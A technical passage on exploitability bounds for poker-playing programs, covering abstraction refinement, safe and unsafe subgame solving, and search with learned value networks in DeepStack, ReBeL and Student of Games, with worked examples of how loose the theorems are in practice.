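These theorems are consistent with the Leduc experiments, where refining an abstraction sometimes made its solution more exploitable. The theorems only give an upper bound on exploitability, so a refinement could, for example, lower the bound from 26 to 8 while the true exploitability rises from 1 to 2.

The matrix game from those experiments can be extended to do this. The row player chooses A or B, and the column player chooses a, b, c or d. The column player's losses for these four options are (7, 7), (2, 10), (8, 5) and (0, 6) respectively, with the first number for A and the second for B. The extension adds an option e, with a loss of 20 against both A and B. No sensible column player would choose e, so the value of the game remains 16/3.

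Suppose an abstraction gives the column player only a and b. To apply the payoff bound, we match each missing option to the closest one available. Matching c to a gives an error of at most 2, and matching d to b gives at most 4, but matching e to a gives an error of 13. The bound on the row player's exploitability is twice the largest error, or 26. The actual exploitability depends on which equilibrium the solver returns, and is at most 1.58.

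Adding c and e to the abstraction leaves only d missing, with an error of 4, so the bound falls to 8. But restoring c makes the row player choose A more often, which the opponent can exploit by playing d, and the true exploitability rises to 2.06.

The theorems limit how bad a pathology can get, because the exploitability of any strategy the solver returns can't exceed the bound for the abstraction it solved. If a sequence of refinements drives the bound to zero, it must eventually drive exploitability to zero too, even if some of the refinements increase it.

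### Actions on a continuous scale

An auction bid or a transmitter's power level can take any value, so a game with such actions has infinitely many branches. Researchers had usually picked a few values by judgment. The 2015 theorem gave the first general bound on the error this causes.

It applies when every action in the range leads to a subtree of the same shape, and only the payoffs and chance probabilities vary with the action. Suppose they change at no more than a fixed rate, and that wherever chance picks from a continuous range, all values are equally likely. Kroer and Sandholm prove that evenly spaced points then minimize the bound. To cover a range from $\alpha$ to $\beta$ with $k$ points, the designer divides it into $k$ equal parts and uses the midpoint of each:

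$$a_l=\alpha+\Big(l-\tfrac12\Big)\frac{\beta-\alpha}{k},\qquad l=1,\dots,k.$$

No action is then more than $(\beta-\alpha)/2k$ from its nearest point. For example, suppose bids run from 0 to 100 and a one-unit change in a bid changes the payoffs by at most one unit. With ten points, at 5, 15 and so on up to 95, the largest payoff error is 5 and ε is 10. Doubling the number of points halves both.

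Poker programs do not use the theorem's even spacing. One abstraction that Kroer and Sandholm describe allows bets of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 times the pot, plus all-in, which is about 133 times the pot at the start of a hand. Even spacing would make nearly all the allowed bets enormous.

Kroer and Sandholm attribute the mismatch to the condition on shape. If a player with 2.5 chips bets one, the opponent can raise by another chip and the player can still call. After a bet of two, the player doesn't have enough left for that sequence. Different bets therefore lead to subtrees with different actions, so the theorem doesn't apply. A designer could add dummy actions to make the shapes match, but they don't know how this would affect the bound.

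### Choosing what to keep

Kroer and Sandholm proved in 2014 that finding the abstraction of a given size that minimizes their error bound is NP-hard. The problem remains NP-hard for continuous actions if the error can change abruptly along the range. If the error function is convex, an algorithm can find the best points in polynomial time.

These hardness results concern the bound, which may be a poor guide to exploitability. Designing the least exploitable abstraction is also a circular problem, since it is hard to know which actions matter without first solving the game.

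*Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2015) presents an algorithm that grows the abstraction while solving it. The algorithm starts CFR with a few actions and keeps estimating each player's regret for not having the missing ones. Under CFR, regret for the included actions grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, $T$. If a missing action would have been profitable, its regret grows in proportion to $T$, so the algorithm eventually detects the action and adds it.

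The algorithm keeps its earlier work instead of restarting CFR after every addition. It treats the new action as if it had been available from the start but never chosen, and solves a small auxiliary game to fill in how the opponent would have replied. The player may still regret not having used the action, so the algorithm gives the first $T$ rounds a reduced weight $w$. After $T'$ further rounds, the average strategies form a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the enlarged game, where $\varepsilon$ is the larger of the two players' errors, given by the CFR-BR formula with $wT+T'$ in place of the number of rounds.

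They tested the algorithm on a version of Leduc hold'em in which players can bet any amount from 1% to 100% of the pot. This game is infinite, but they could still measure exploitability because payoffs scale with bet size and one calculation can cover a whole range of bets. Three fixed abstractions, with two, three and five bet sizes, eventually stopped improving. The best version of the growing abstraction was less exploitable than all three throughout the run and was still improving at the end.

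This avoids pathologies in the long run, because the algorithm checks for regret in the full game and repairs the abstraction wherever it finds any. But convergence is guaranteed only eventually. If memory or time runs out while the abstraction still lacks profitable actions, the $2\varepsilon$ bound applies only to that abstraction.

### What the bounds give for no-limit hold'em

To use any of these bounds, a designer must know the rules and probabilities of the real game, compute how far the abstraction departs from them, and have a solution whose remaining error is known. The program must also play that solution rather than recompute its strategy during the game. Poker easily meets the first condition. Computing the differences is infeasible for a tree with 10<sup>161</sup> information sets unless they follow a simple pattern. Real abstractions rule out such a pattern because they leave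 out bets that lead to subtrees of different shapes and merge hands that follow different histories. Kroer and Sandholm note that the best practical card abstractions don't satisfy the conditions of the earlier theorems.

The guarantee would be weak even if the conditions held. Suppose an abstraction keeps every bet but merges hands of different strengths, and that this changes the winner of the showdown in a fraction $q$ of deals. Both players can be all-in by then with 200 big blinds each, so a wrong winner changes the payoff by 400 big blinds. The payoff error is an average over deals but takes the worst case over the players' actions, so it is at least $400q$, which makes ε at least $800q$. For ε to be below the 0.75 big blinds that a player loses by always folding, merging would have to change the winner in fewer than one deal in 1,000. For ε to be within a professional's winning margin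 of 50 mbb/g, the limit would be one deal in 16,000.

Practical abstractions are far coarser than this. Fu and colleagues calculated that the mainstream methods, when they discard earlier rounds, can distinguish at most 20,687 classes of hand in the last round of hold'em. After merging suits, 2.4 billion hands remain, so each class contains about 117,000 hands on average.

Fu and colleagues call this limit a "resolution bound". It is the most detailed abstraction that a given method could produce, and it doesn't bound exploitability. They expect the solution of a more detailed abstraction to play better, but acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed. Keeping the history of each hand raises the limit in the last round to about 639 million classes.

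*KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turns that idea into a practical method that groups hands by their chances of winning in the current and earlier rounds. In a small three-round hold'em game, it outperformed the mainstream methods with the same number of groups. This result is useful for designing abstractions, but it comes from solving a small game and doesn't give a numerical bound for no-limit hold'em.

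## What safe subgame solving guarantees

By the last rounds of a poker hand, most of the game tree can no longer be reached, and a program can solve the remaining part, called a subgame, in far more detail than its blueprint allowed. The subgame contains every deal of private cards that fits the shared cards and the bets so far, and everything that can happen afterwards. Libratus recomputed its strategy for subgames during play.

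The abstraction theorems don't cover a program that uses subgame solving, because it no longer plays the solution of its abstraction. The main theorems on subgame solving guarantee that the recomputed strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint it replaces.

### Why solving a subgame alone fails

In chess, the best move depends only on the current position, so a program can ignore positions that can no longer be reached. This doesn't work when information is hidden. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) demonstrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 chooses secretly and then player 2 chooses. Player 2's choice is the subgame.

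At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability 1/3. Suppose player 2 discards its strategy and computes a new one, assuming that player 1 still plays this way. Rock, paper and scissors all average zero against player 1's strategy, so every strategy is a valid solution, including "always rock". If player 2 adopts "always rock", player 1 can switch to paper and win every game, so player 2's exploitability rises from 0 to 1.

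*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss. A coin is flipped, and only player 1 sees how it lands. Player 1 can then play on or sell the coin, which earns $0.50 if it landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses heads or tails, and player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. Player 2 can also forfeit and pay player 1 $1, which is never better than guessing.

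Player 2 should guess heads a quarter of the time. Player 1 then earns as much from playing on as from selling, whichever side the coin landed on, and the game value is zero. If selling pays with tails instead of heads, player 2 should guess heads three quarters of the time. The guessing subgame is the same in both cases, but the right way to play it depends on the value of selling, an option player 1 has already turned down.

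### Unsafe solving

The simplest method, unsafe subgame solving, assumes that both players followed the blueprint until the subgame began. The program calculates the probability of each hidden hand under that assumption, then solves the subgame. The "always rock" example shows how this can go wrong.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) analysed subgame solving as "endgame solving" in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*. They point out that rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium and one endgame, so the failure there isn't caused by combining pieces of different equilibria. It can happen even if the program has solved both parts of the game exactly.

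Solving an endgame on its own provably limits exploitability in the full game under the following condition. Suppose any strategy exploitable for more than $\varepsilon$ in the full game is exploitable for more than $\delta$ by an opponent who changes only their play within the endgame. Then a $\delta$-equilibrium of the endgame gives an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the full game. If player 1 openly picks one of several games and the players then play it, the condition holds with $\varepsilon = \delta$. In rock-paper-scissors, player 1 has no move in the endgame, so $\varepsilon$ is 1 even when $\delta$ is zero.

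Ganzfried and Sandholm call this result "admittedly somewhat trivial", because the condition nearly assumes the conclusion. They did not establish where poker falls between the two extremes.

### Letting the opponent opt out

Burch and colleagues found a method that needs no assumption about how the opponent has played. For each hand the opponent might hold at the start of the subgame, the program computes how much the opponent could win from the blueprint by aiming for this subgame and playing a best response there. Write this value as $v(I;s)$, where $I$ is the opponent's information set and $s$ is the blueprint. Let $s'$ be the strategy that uses the new solution in the subgame and the blueprint elsewhere. The theorem is:

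$$\text{if } v(I;s') \le v(I;s) \text{ for every } I \text{ at the start of the subgame, then } e(s') \le e(s).$$

The proof works back from the subgame to the start of the game. At each earlier decision, the opponent's best response picks the most valuable option. Options that lead into the subgame are worth no more than before, and all the others are worth the same, so the value of the best option can't have increased.

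The program finds such a strategy by solving a modified subgame called a gadget game. Chance deals a starting position, with probabilities that depend on the cards and the program's own earlier play but not on the opponent's. After seeing their hand, the opponent either takes a payoff of $v(I;s)$ and stops or enters the subgame. The opponent can get at least the blueprint values by always taking the payoff, and the program can prevent them from getting more by playing the blueprint. At equilibrium, therefore, the opponent can't gain by entering with any hand.

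In rock-paper-scissors, the three payments are zero. If player 2 always picks rock, player 1 enters with paper and wins. The values of rock, paper and scissors to player 1 always add up to zero, so player 2 can keep all three from exceeding zero only by making each one zero, which requires playing each move a third of the time.

The theorem requires a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall. Real solvers also make errors, and Burch and colleagues prove that these raise exploitability by at most

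$$(n-1)\,\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_R.$$

Here $n$ is the number of opponent information sets at the start of the subgame, $\varepsilon_S$ is an upper bound on how much the opponent could improve on their original strategy at any of these sets, and $\varepsilon_R$ is the new strategy's exploitability in the gadget game. In hold'em $n$ is over 1,000, so small errors in the stored values could add up.

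Safe subgame solving with a gadget game was tested in Leduc hold'em by keeping the first betting round of an almost exact equilibrium and recomputing the second. Exploitability approached zero as the solver ran longer, but with an unsafe method it levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand. A second test started from an abstraction's solution that was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. The gadget game reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while the unsafe method produced 0.39.

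### Maximizing the margin

The blueprint is itself a solution of the gadget game, so a solver may return it unchanged. To avoid this, *Refining subgames in large imperfect information games* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) maximizes the subgame margin, which is the smallest reduction in the opponent's value across all hands under the new strategy. If a best response reaches the subgame, exploitability falls by an amount at least proportional to the margin.

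Coin Toss shows how the methods differ. Suppose that player 2's blueprint guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. Playing on is then worth 0 to player 1 with heads and 0.50 with tails. The blueprint for player 1 plays on more often with heads, so the unsafe method concludes that heads is likelier and always guesses it. Exploitability is in dollars per game:

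| Method | Player 2's strategy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | heads 1/2, tails 1/4, forfeit 1/4 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe | always heads | 0.75 |
| Gadget game | heads at least 1/2, tails at least 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Maximum margin | heads 5/8, tails 3/8 | 0.375 |
| Maximum margin with reach | heads 1/2, tails 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Optimal | heads 1/4, tails 3/4 | 0 |

The maximum-margin strategy is in the middle of the range that the plain gadget game allows. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that this can happen in general, contrary to a widely held belief that maximizing the margin is always better. A gadget game can have infinitely many equilibria, which are equally good in the gadget game but can differ greatly in real exploitability, because the gadget game doesn't reward the solver for playing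 well against hands with which the opponent opts out.

Kubíček and colleagues make the opponent choose every option at the start with at least a tiny probability, so the solver has to respond sensibly to every hand. In their experiments, this could cut exploitability by more than half compared with standard solvers. They also show that in some games, no equilibrium of either gadget game contains the best way to continue.

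### Counting the opponent's earlier mistakes

The maximum-margin strategy in Coin Toss protects player 2 against a player 1 who plays on with heads. This protection is mostly wasted, because player 1 would do better to sell with heads. Brown and Sandholm's reach method accounts for what the opponent gave up to get to the subgame, an amount they call a gift. With heads, player 1 earns 0.50 by selling and 0 by playing on against the blueprint, so the gift is 0.50. The method adds the gift to player 1's payoff for opting out with heads, which leaves player 2 free to defend against tails.

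In hold'em, a seven and a two of different suits is considered the worst starting hand, and a player should fold it immediately. In their paper on Libratus, Brown and Sandholm note that earlier safe methods would still defend against an opponent holding this hand in later subgames. A program can let the hand's value to the opponent rise a little in those subgames, as long as folding it at the start remains the better choice.

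Brown and Sandholm's theorem covers a program that solves many separate subgames. Let $s'$ be its complete strategy, and let $s^{-S}$ be the same strategy with the blueprint restored in subgame $S$. If a best response to $s'$ reaches an information set $I$ at the start of $S$, then

$$e(s') \le e(s^{-S}) - p(I)\,M_r(I),$$

where $p(I)$ is the probability that chance and the program's own play allow the opponent to reach $I$, and $M_r(I)$ is the reduction in the opponent's value plus the gifts.

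The program must not overestimate the gifts. Solving other subgames may reduce the value of the option that the opponent turned down, so the theorem uses a lower bound on each gift. In their experiments, Brown and Sandholm counted only alternatives that end the game at once, such as folding. When several subgames can follow the same mistake, the program must also divide the gift among them. In hold'em, a gift from the first betting round must be divided among 1,755 types of flop.

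### Estimates in place of best responses

All of these methods let the opponent keep what a best response could win from the blueprint, which may be a lot. Brown and Sandholm also tried replacing those payments with estimates of what the opponent would win against a much better strategy. Let $s^*$ be the least exploitable strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames, and let $\Delta$ be the largest error in the estimated values against it, over every subgame and every hand. If players have no private actions, maximizing the margin with these estimates gives

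$$e(s') \le e(s^*) + 2\Delta.$$

This could be a much better bound than the blueprint's exploitability, but the new strategy could be more exploitable than the blueprint if the estimates are bad.

One experiment gives some reason to trust the estimates. In a version of hold'em that ends after the flop, Brown and Sandholm found that perfect play wins 37 mbb/g in one seat and loses 37 in the other. They then solved an abstraction 0.02% of the game's size. Against best responses, its strategies lost 21 mbb/g in the seat where perfect play wins and 112 in the other. Yet the abstraction's estimate of the game value was 35 mbb/g, close to the true 37. However, the game value is an average over all hands, in which errors can cancel, while $\Delta$ is the largest error for any hand.

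### Measured exploitability

Brown and Sandholm measured these methods in versions of hold'em that end after the flop or the turn (the fourth shared card). They allowed few enough bet sizes to compute best responses exactly. The blueprints sorted hands into buckets after the last shared card, and the subgame solvers distinguished every hand. The figures are in mbb/g:

| Strategy | Small flop game, 30,000 buckets | Large flop game, 2,000 buckets | Large flop game, 30,000 buckets | Turn game, 20,000 buckets |
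|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 9.1 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 0.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Gadget game | 5.4 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Maximum margin | 4.3 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Maximum margin with reach | 4.1 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Estimates | 2.4 | 41.9 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| Estimates with reach and allowance for error | 2.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

The three methods that guarantee a result no worse than the blueprint always reduced exploitability, but only by about a third in the turn game. Unsafe solving usually reduced it much more. In the large flop game, though, unsafe solving lowered exploitability when the blueprint was coarse but made it nearly ten times higher when the blueprint was finer, and a designer who couldn't measure exploitability would have had no warning of the increase.

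Solving with estimates also did well, although it has no guarantee relative to the blueprint. The method in the last row treats each estimate as uncertain, so the solver won't give up a large gain against one hand to avoid a tiny loss against another. It never did much worse than unsafe solving, and it avoided the failure in the large flop game.

### Bets outside the abstraction

Translating an unlisted bet can make the program wrong about the size of the pot and how many chips each player has left. In an example from Ganzfried and Sandholm, the pot holds 5,000 chips and each player has 17,500 left. The opponent bets 10,000, which the program treats as 5,000. If the program calls, it acts as though the pot held 15,000 chips and each player had 12,500 left, when the pot actually holds 25,000 and each player has 7,500.

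Nested subgame solving avoids this. Each time the opponent makes an unlisted bet, the program builds and solves a subgame that starts with the actual bet. Brown and Sandholm tested the method in a flop game where the opponent could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot, and the program's abstraction lacked the middle size. With translation, the program was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/g, about twice as much as a player who always folds. Nested solving with the reach method reduced this to 119 mbb/g.

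But nested solving loses the guarantee relative to the blueprint, because the blueprint contains no response to the missing bet. A designer could define a response by translation and guarantee to do no worse, but that response would be so exploitable that the guarantee would be weak. Brown and Sandholm instead use estimates, taking the opponent's value just before the bet when the opponent can use only the bets in the abstraction. This works unless the missing bet is much better for the opponent than those bets, in which case the estimate is too low and $\Delta$ is large.

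Libratus used this method. Brown and Sandholm say it has a provable safety guarantee, meaning the $2\Delta$ bound. They acknowledge that they don't know the true values against $s^*$, which they would need to compute $\Delta$ for no-limit hold'em.

### Subgames that are too large

The theorems also assume that the program solves the real subgame, or at least that its error there is known. In practice, the program often solves an abstraction of the subgame. Ganzfried and Sandholm's program merged hands in the last betting round. In one example, it sorted the 1,081 possible hands into 38 groups for one player and 35 for the other. Libratus treated each hand separately in its subgames but still limited the bets it considered.

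An exact solution of an abstract subgame has no error within the abstraction, but $\varepsilon_R$ is the error against an opponent who can use every real bet and tell every hand apart. A solver that works only within the abstraction can't measure this error, and the pathologies found in whole games could also occur in subgames.

In other games the subgame is too large because of hidden information. Standard methods include every position consistent with the players' common knowledge. In poker this means at most 1,326 hands per player, but in dark chess, where players see only part of the board, there can be far too many positions. Kubíček and colleagues explain that solving without common knowledge, a method Zhang and Sandholm introduced in 2021, considers only some of these positions. Zhang and Sandholm later used this approach to reach superhuman play in dark chess. The theorem of Burch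 and colleagues requires that the opponent's value not rise at any information set at the start of the subgame, including those the solver leaves out, so it doesn't apply directly and safety needs further conditions.

### How much the guarantee is worth

Even when every assumption holds, the basic guarantee is only that

$$e(s') \le e(s) + \text{solving error}.$$

We can't calculate this bound without knowing the blueprint's exploitability $e(s)$. If the blueprint were one of the programs that lost more than 3,000 mbb/g to a simple counter-strategy, the bound would be above 3,000 mbb/g, far more than a player loses by always folding. With subgame solving, the program might be much less exploitable than the bound, as measurements in small games suggest, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

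The $2\Delta$ bound replaces $e(s)$ with $e(s^*)$, which is also unknown. Since $s^*$ follows the blueprint outside the subgames, it keeps any mistakes the blueprint makes before reaching them. Libratus normally started subgame solving in the third betting round, so it could not correct its blueprint's play in the first two rounds unless the remaining tree was already small enough to solve.

For several years, designers who wanted to win matches didn't use safe methods. Brown and Sandholm say that safe methods did significantly worse than unsafe solving head to head because they were too conservative. Ganzfried and Sandholm's unsafe solver improved their program's results by 87 ± 50 mbb/g against Hyperborean and 29 ± 25 against Slumbot, counting only hands that reached the last betting round. In the Leduc experiments of Burch and colleagues, the unsafe method also did slightly better against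 the original strategy, by 0.004 chips per hand, but was much more exploitable. The unsafe method assumes that the opponent plays like the blueprint, which was true in that test.

### Three or more players

With two players, limiting the opponent's gains also limits the program's losses, but with more players, a change in the program's strategy can also move money between opponents. For example, if the program starts winning a chip from one opponent and losing a chip to another, its total is unchanged, but the first opponent may now be able to gain a chip by playing differently.

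Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, prove the first safety theorem for this case when the players act independently. They bound the gap, the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. If one player $i$ changes from $s_i$ to $s_i'$ within a subgame and everyone else keeps to the blueprint, then

$$\text{Gap}(s') \le \text{Gap}(s) + A_i + \varepsilon_i + \sum_q M_q + \Theta.$$

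The four added terms are:

- $A_i$ is the most that player $i$ could have gained by changing strategy within the subgame. It matters because opponents who now lose more there have more to gain by staying out.
- $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of that possible gain that the new strategy misses.
- $M_q$ is how much opponent $q$ can win above the blueprint values by playing a best response in the subgame, weighted by how likely the other players and chance make each starting position.
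- $\Theta$ limits how much the players' combined winnings can change. It is zero in poker unless the house takes a fee.

The theorem requires perfect recall and a subgame that starts from a public state and runs to the end of the game, so it doesn't cover a search that stops early and relies on a learned value function. Since the bound depends on the new strategy, the program computes it after solving the subgame and keeps the blueprint if the bound is too high.

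Li and Huang tested this rule in three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker, counting a change as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes. Solving with the standard gadget game was harmful in 29% of cases in Kuhn poker and in 2% of cases in Leduc poker. The rule rejected every harmful change and accepted 41% of all changes in Kuhn and 86% in Leduc. In six-player Kuhn poker, solving a subgame typically took 170 minutes, and the check took about 27 seconds. Computing the gap of the whole game directly took about as long as the check, so the check would save time only in larger games.

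The result is again relative to the blueprint. With more than two players, a strategy can be unsafe even if its gap is zero. Pluribus solved subgames during play without any safety guarantee.

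## Guarantees for search that relies on learned values

Safe subgame solving works best near the end of a hand, when a program can solve everything that remains. Earlier in a hand of no-limit hold'em, too much of the game is left to solve. DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games therefore look only a few moves ahead and use a neural network to estimate what each player can expect from there. Theorems bound the exploitability of all three, but the bounds depend on the network's largest error. None of their papers computes that error for a full-size game.

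### Values that depend on earlier play

A chess program can stop its search at any position and estimate the position's value. In a game with hidden cards, the value also depends on the strategies the players used to reach the position. Suppose A bets in the three-card game and B holds the queen. B's situation is worth −1 chip if A bluffs with a third of its jacks, and zero if A bluffs with every jack, but B sees the same thing in both cases. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that a network given only the public history is evaluating a position with no well-defined value.

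All three programs therefore also give the network each player's range, meaning the probability that the player holds each possible hand. The public state and the two ranges together are called a public belief state. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) explain the idea with a game in which each player holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. They then change the game so that the players can't see their own cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each card, and a referee who can see the cards picks an action using the probabilities for the card the player holds. Everyone can then calculate the same 104 card probabilities, so neither player has private information. But a position now includes those 104 continuous numbers, and a single move consists of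 156 probabilities, one for each action with each card.

### How the three programs search

When DeepStack acts early in a hand, it runs CFR on a tree that stops at the end of the betting round. Each iteration changes the players' strategies and therefore the ranges at the bottom of the tree, so DeepStack queries its network again each time. It then plays one action and discards the strategy, keeping only its own range and estimates of what the opponent could win with each hand. At its next decision, it uses those estimates as the opt-out payoffs in a gadget game.

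Moravčík and colleagues calculate that stopping the search after four actions reduces the game from 10<sup>160</sup> decision points to at most 10<sup>17</sup>. Considering only a few bet sizes reduces it further to about 10<sup>7</sup>, which a single graphics card can solve in under five seconds. They trained the networks beforehand on millions of randomly generated poker situations.

ReBeL, by Brown and colleagues, learns from self-play instead. Each search produces values for the position where it started, and the network trains on those values. The program then moves to a position at the bottom of the tree and searches again. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) also learns from self-play, but it grows its tree during the search, adding the positions that seem most relevant. It has played chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives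 chase a hidden fugitive.

### The theorems

Moravčík and colleagues state DeepStack's guarantee in a short form. If the network's values have error less than $\varepsilon$ and the program runs $T$ iterations of CFR at each decision, exploitability is less than

$$k_1\varepsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. Their proof gives a more detailed bound. After $d$ re-solving steps, exploitability is at most

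$$\frac{(d+1)\,k}{\sqrt{T}} + (2d+1)\,j\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the total error in the learned values over all the opponent's hands, at any position where the search stops, compared with the closest equilibrium of the remaining game. The largest number of such positions below any search tree is $j$. The largest value of $\Delta|I|\sqrt{A}$ for any search tree is $k$, where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs, $|I|$ is the number of information sets in the tree and $A$ is the largest number of actions at any of those sets.

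The ReBeL theorem assumes that the network's error is at most $\delta$ at every public belief state where a search stops. It concludes that the program plays a Nash equilibrium to within

$$\delta C_1 + \frac{\delta C_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

with constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ that depend on the game. The second $\delta$ looks like a mistake. With a perfect network the whole expression would be zero, even after a single iteration of CFR. The key step of the proof gives $k_2\delta + k_3/\sqrt{T}$, which has the same form as DeepStack's bound.

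Instead of using a gadget game, ReBeL picks one CFR iteration at random and assumes both players followed that iteration's strategies. The strategy from a single pick may be easy to exploit, such as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, but the average over all the random picks is close to an equilibrium. The bound would not hold against an opponent who could predict the picks.

For Student of Games, Schmid and colleagues prove that exploitability after $D$ re-solving steps is at most

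$$(5D+2)\left(F\varepsilon + NU\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}\right).$$

$F$, $N$ and $U$ are upper bounds on, respectively, the number of positions where the network supplies values, the number of information sets inside the search tree, and the difference in value between any two strategies. The full version of the theorem replaces $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon + \xi$. It assumes that there is some strategy for the rest of the game that the players can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by changing, and that the network matches this strategy's values to within $\xi$.

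This definition fixes a problem with DeepStack's. Suppose player 1 secretly picks heads with probability 0.501, and player 2 wins one point by picking the other side and loses one point otherwise. Player 2's only best response is to pick tails, which makes heads worth −1 to player 1 and tails worth 1. If the probability of heads falls to 0.499, player 2 should switch to heads, and the two values swap. A network that outputs zero for both has a total error of 2 by DeepStack's measure. By the newer measure it has almost no error, because both values are zero when player 2 picks evenly, and picking evenly earns player 2 only 0.002 less than the best response.

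The networks compute continuous functions, so they can't reproduce a jump. In this example, any continuous function has a total error of about 2 or more on at least one side of the jump. DeepStack's theorem remains true in such a game, but more training can't make its $\varepsilon$ small.

### Average error and worst-case error

All three theorems need a limit on the network's error at every situation the search might query. The definitions for Student of Games take the maximum error over every public state and every pair of ranges. Training gives an average error over sampled situations, which does not limit the worst case. For DeepStack, Moravčík and colleagues report an average Huber loss (a standard training penalty that grows more slowly than squared error when errors are large) of 0.026 of the pot for one network and 0.034 for the other, on situations held back from training. They note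 that these figures may overstate the error, since a situation can have several equilibria with different values.

Suppose an opponent begins a game by openly choosing one of 1,000 positions. The program can then decline, which ends the game at zero, or play on, which loses one point in every position. Its network correctly estimates the value of playing on as −1 in 999 positions, but estimates it as +0.5 in position 617. The average error is only 0.0015, and a test on 100 random positions would miss the mistake about nine times in ten. The program plays on only in position 617, so it loses an average of 0.001 points per game to an opponent who chooses at random, but one point per game to an opponent who always chooses 617.

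Self-play might not correct this. If the opponent uses the same network, the network predicts that the opponent will lose half a point at position 617, so the opponent avoids that position and the program gets no training there. To reduce this problem, ReBeL's training makes one player take a random action a quarter of the time. Random actions would eventually reach position 617, but in a large game they can reach only a tiny fraction of the positions.

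Hidden information makes the problem worse because the network's input includes ranges, of which there are infinitely many. Brown and colleagues point out that even as CFR approaches an equilibrium, the ranges on a single iteration could be anything, since only the average has to converge. The network may therefore need to be accurate on every possible input. Moravčík and colleagues tried to account for this by generating a wide variety of ranges, including ones unlikely to appear in a solution.

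However, broad coverage can make training less effective. In one of ReBeL's test games, a network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful, while one trained through self-play did well. Self-play concentrates training on the ranges that good players produce. This improves average accuracy in the situations the program usually encounters, but an adversary can choose to steer the game into other situations.

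ReBeL also has a theorem that training reduces the value error to at most $C/\sqrt{T}$ at any public belief state that could come up in play. The theorem assumes an idealized learner that stores the latest value for every state it has sampled, and the proof lets the number of training games go to infinity. A neural network instead generalizes from a finite sample, so the theorem does not bound its error.

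### The constants in a real game

We can estimate the iteration term for DeepStack from its published settings. Each player has 200 big blinds, so payoffs range over 400 big blinds. The search tree has about 10<sup>7</sup> decision points, usually with four actions at each, which makes $k$ about 400 × 10<sup>7</sup> × 2, or 8 billion big blinds. After 1,000 iterations, the first term is about 250 million big blinds even if the program never re-solves, far more than the 200 big blinds a player can lose.

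DeepStack would need about 10<sup>20</sup> iterations per decision to bring this term down to 0.75 big blinds, the loss from always folding. This estimate is optimistic, because the theorem assumes that the search considers every legal bet, which makes the tree up to ten billion times larger. In practice CFR converges much faster than its bound. Brown and colleagues say that top poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for so few.

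The value term has large multipliers too. If a program re-solves three times in a hand and each search stops at 100 positions, DeepStack's formula multiplies the network's error by 700. An error of just over a thousandth of a big blind would then push the bound above the loss from always folding. The formula for Student of Games gives a multiplier of 1,700 in the same case.

The multiplier grows only linearly with the length of the game. Scotland Yard lasts up to 24 rounds, so if Student of Games re-solves in each round after the first, the factor $5D+2$ can reach 117, before counting the positions in each search. The theorems show that more computation and a better network could remove any flaw built into these methods, but they don't give a useful bound for programs of the size that people have built.

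### Differences between the proofs and the programs

The programs also depart from the algorithms in the theorems. DeepStack considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. Moravčík and colleagues state that this voids the guarantee. They tested the effect on 100 random situations in the last betting round. When the only bets were pot-sized and all-in, the values differed from those of a more thorough solution by a total of 25.5 mbb/g over all hands. With nine bet sizes and the same number of iterations, the difference was 18.1 mbb/g. Leaving out bets therefore had a small effect on average, but this is again an average over sampled situations.

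When DeepStack acts first in a betting round, it also relies heavily on an estimate of the opponent's range to speed up the search. The re-solving guarantee no longer holds if that estimate is wrong.

DeepStack's theorem also assumes that the program stores what a best response could win with each hand, but DeepStack stores what the opponent won in the solver's self-play. Moravčík and colleagues had no theoretical justification for this, only tests in which it worked as well or better. Schmid and colleagues later proved a bound for self-play values, which is why their multiplier has $5D$ where DeepStack's has $2d$.

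ReBeL's poker program used a variant of CFR that evaluates positions with ranges from the average strategy, which gives the network a narrower set of inputs. Brown and colleagues proved that a version of this variant converges, but they ran a faster version for which they had no proof. With otherwise identical training, the program beat the former champion Baby Tartanian8 by 9 mbb/g when it used the faster version and lost by 10 mbb/g when it used CFR-D, an earlier variant with a convergence proof.

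ReBeL and Student of Games also restrict the bets they consider in no-limit hold'em. ReBeL uses at most nine actions and adds the opponent's bet to the tree when it isn't among them. Student of Games considers only one bet size of its own in each hand, picked at random between half the pot and the full pot.

### When there is no fixed strategy to measure

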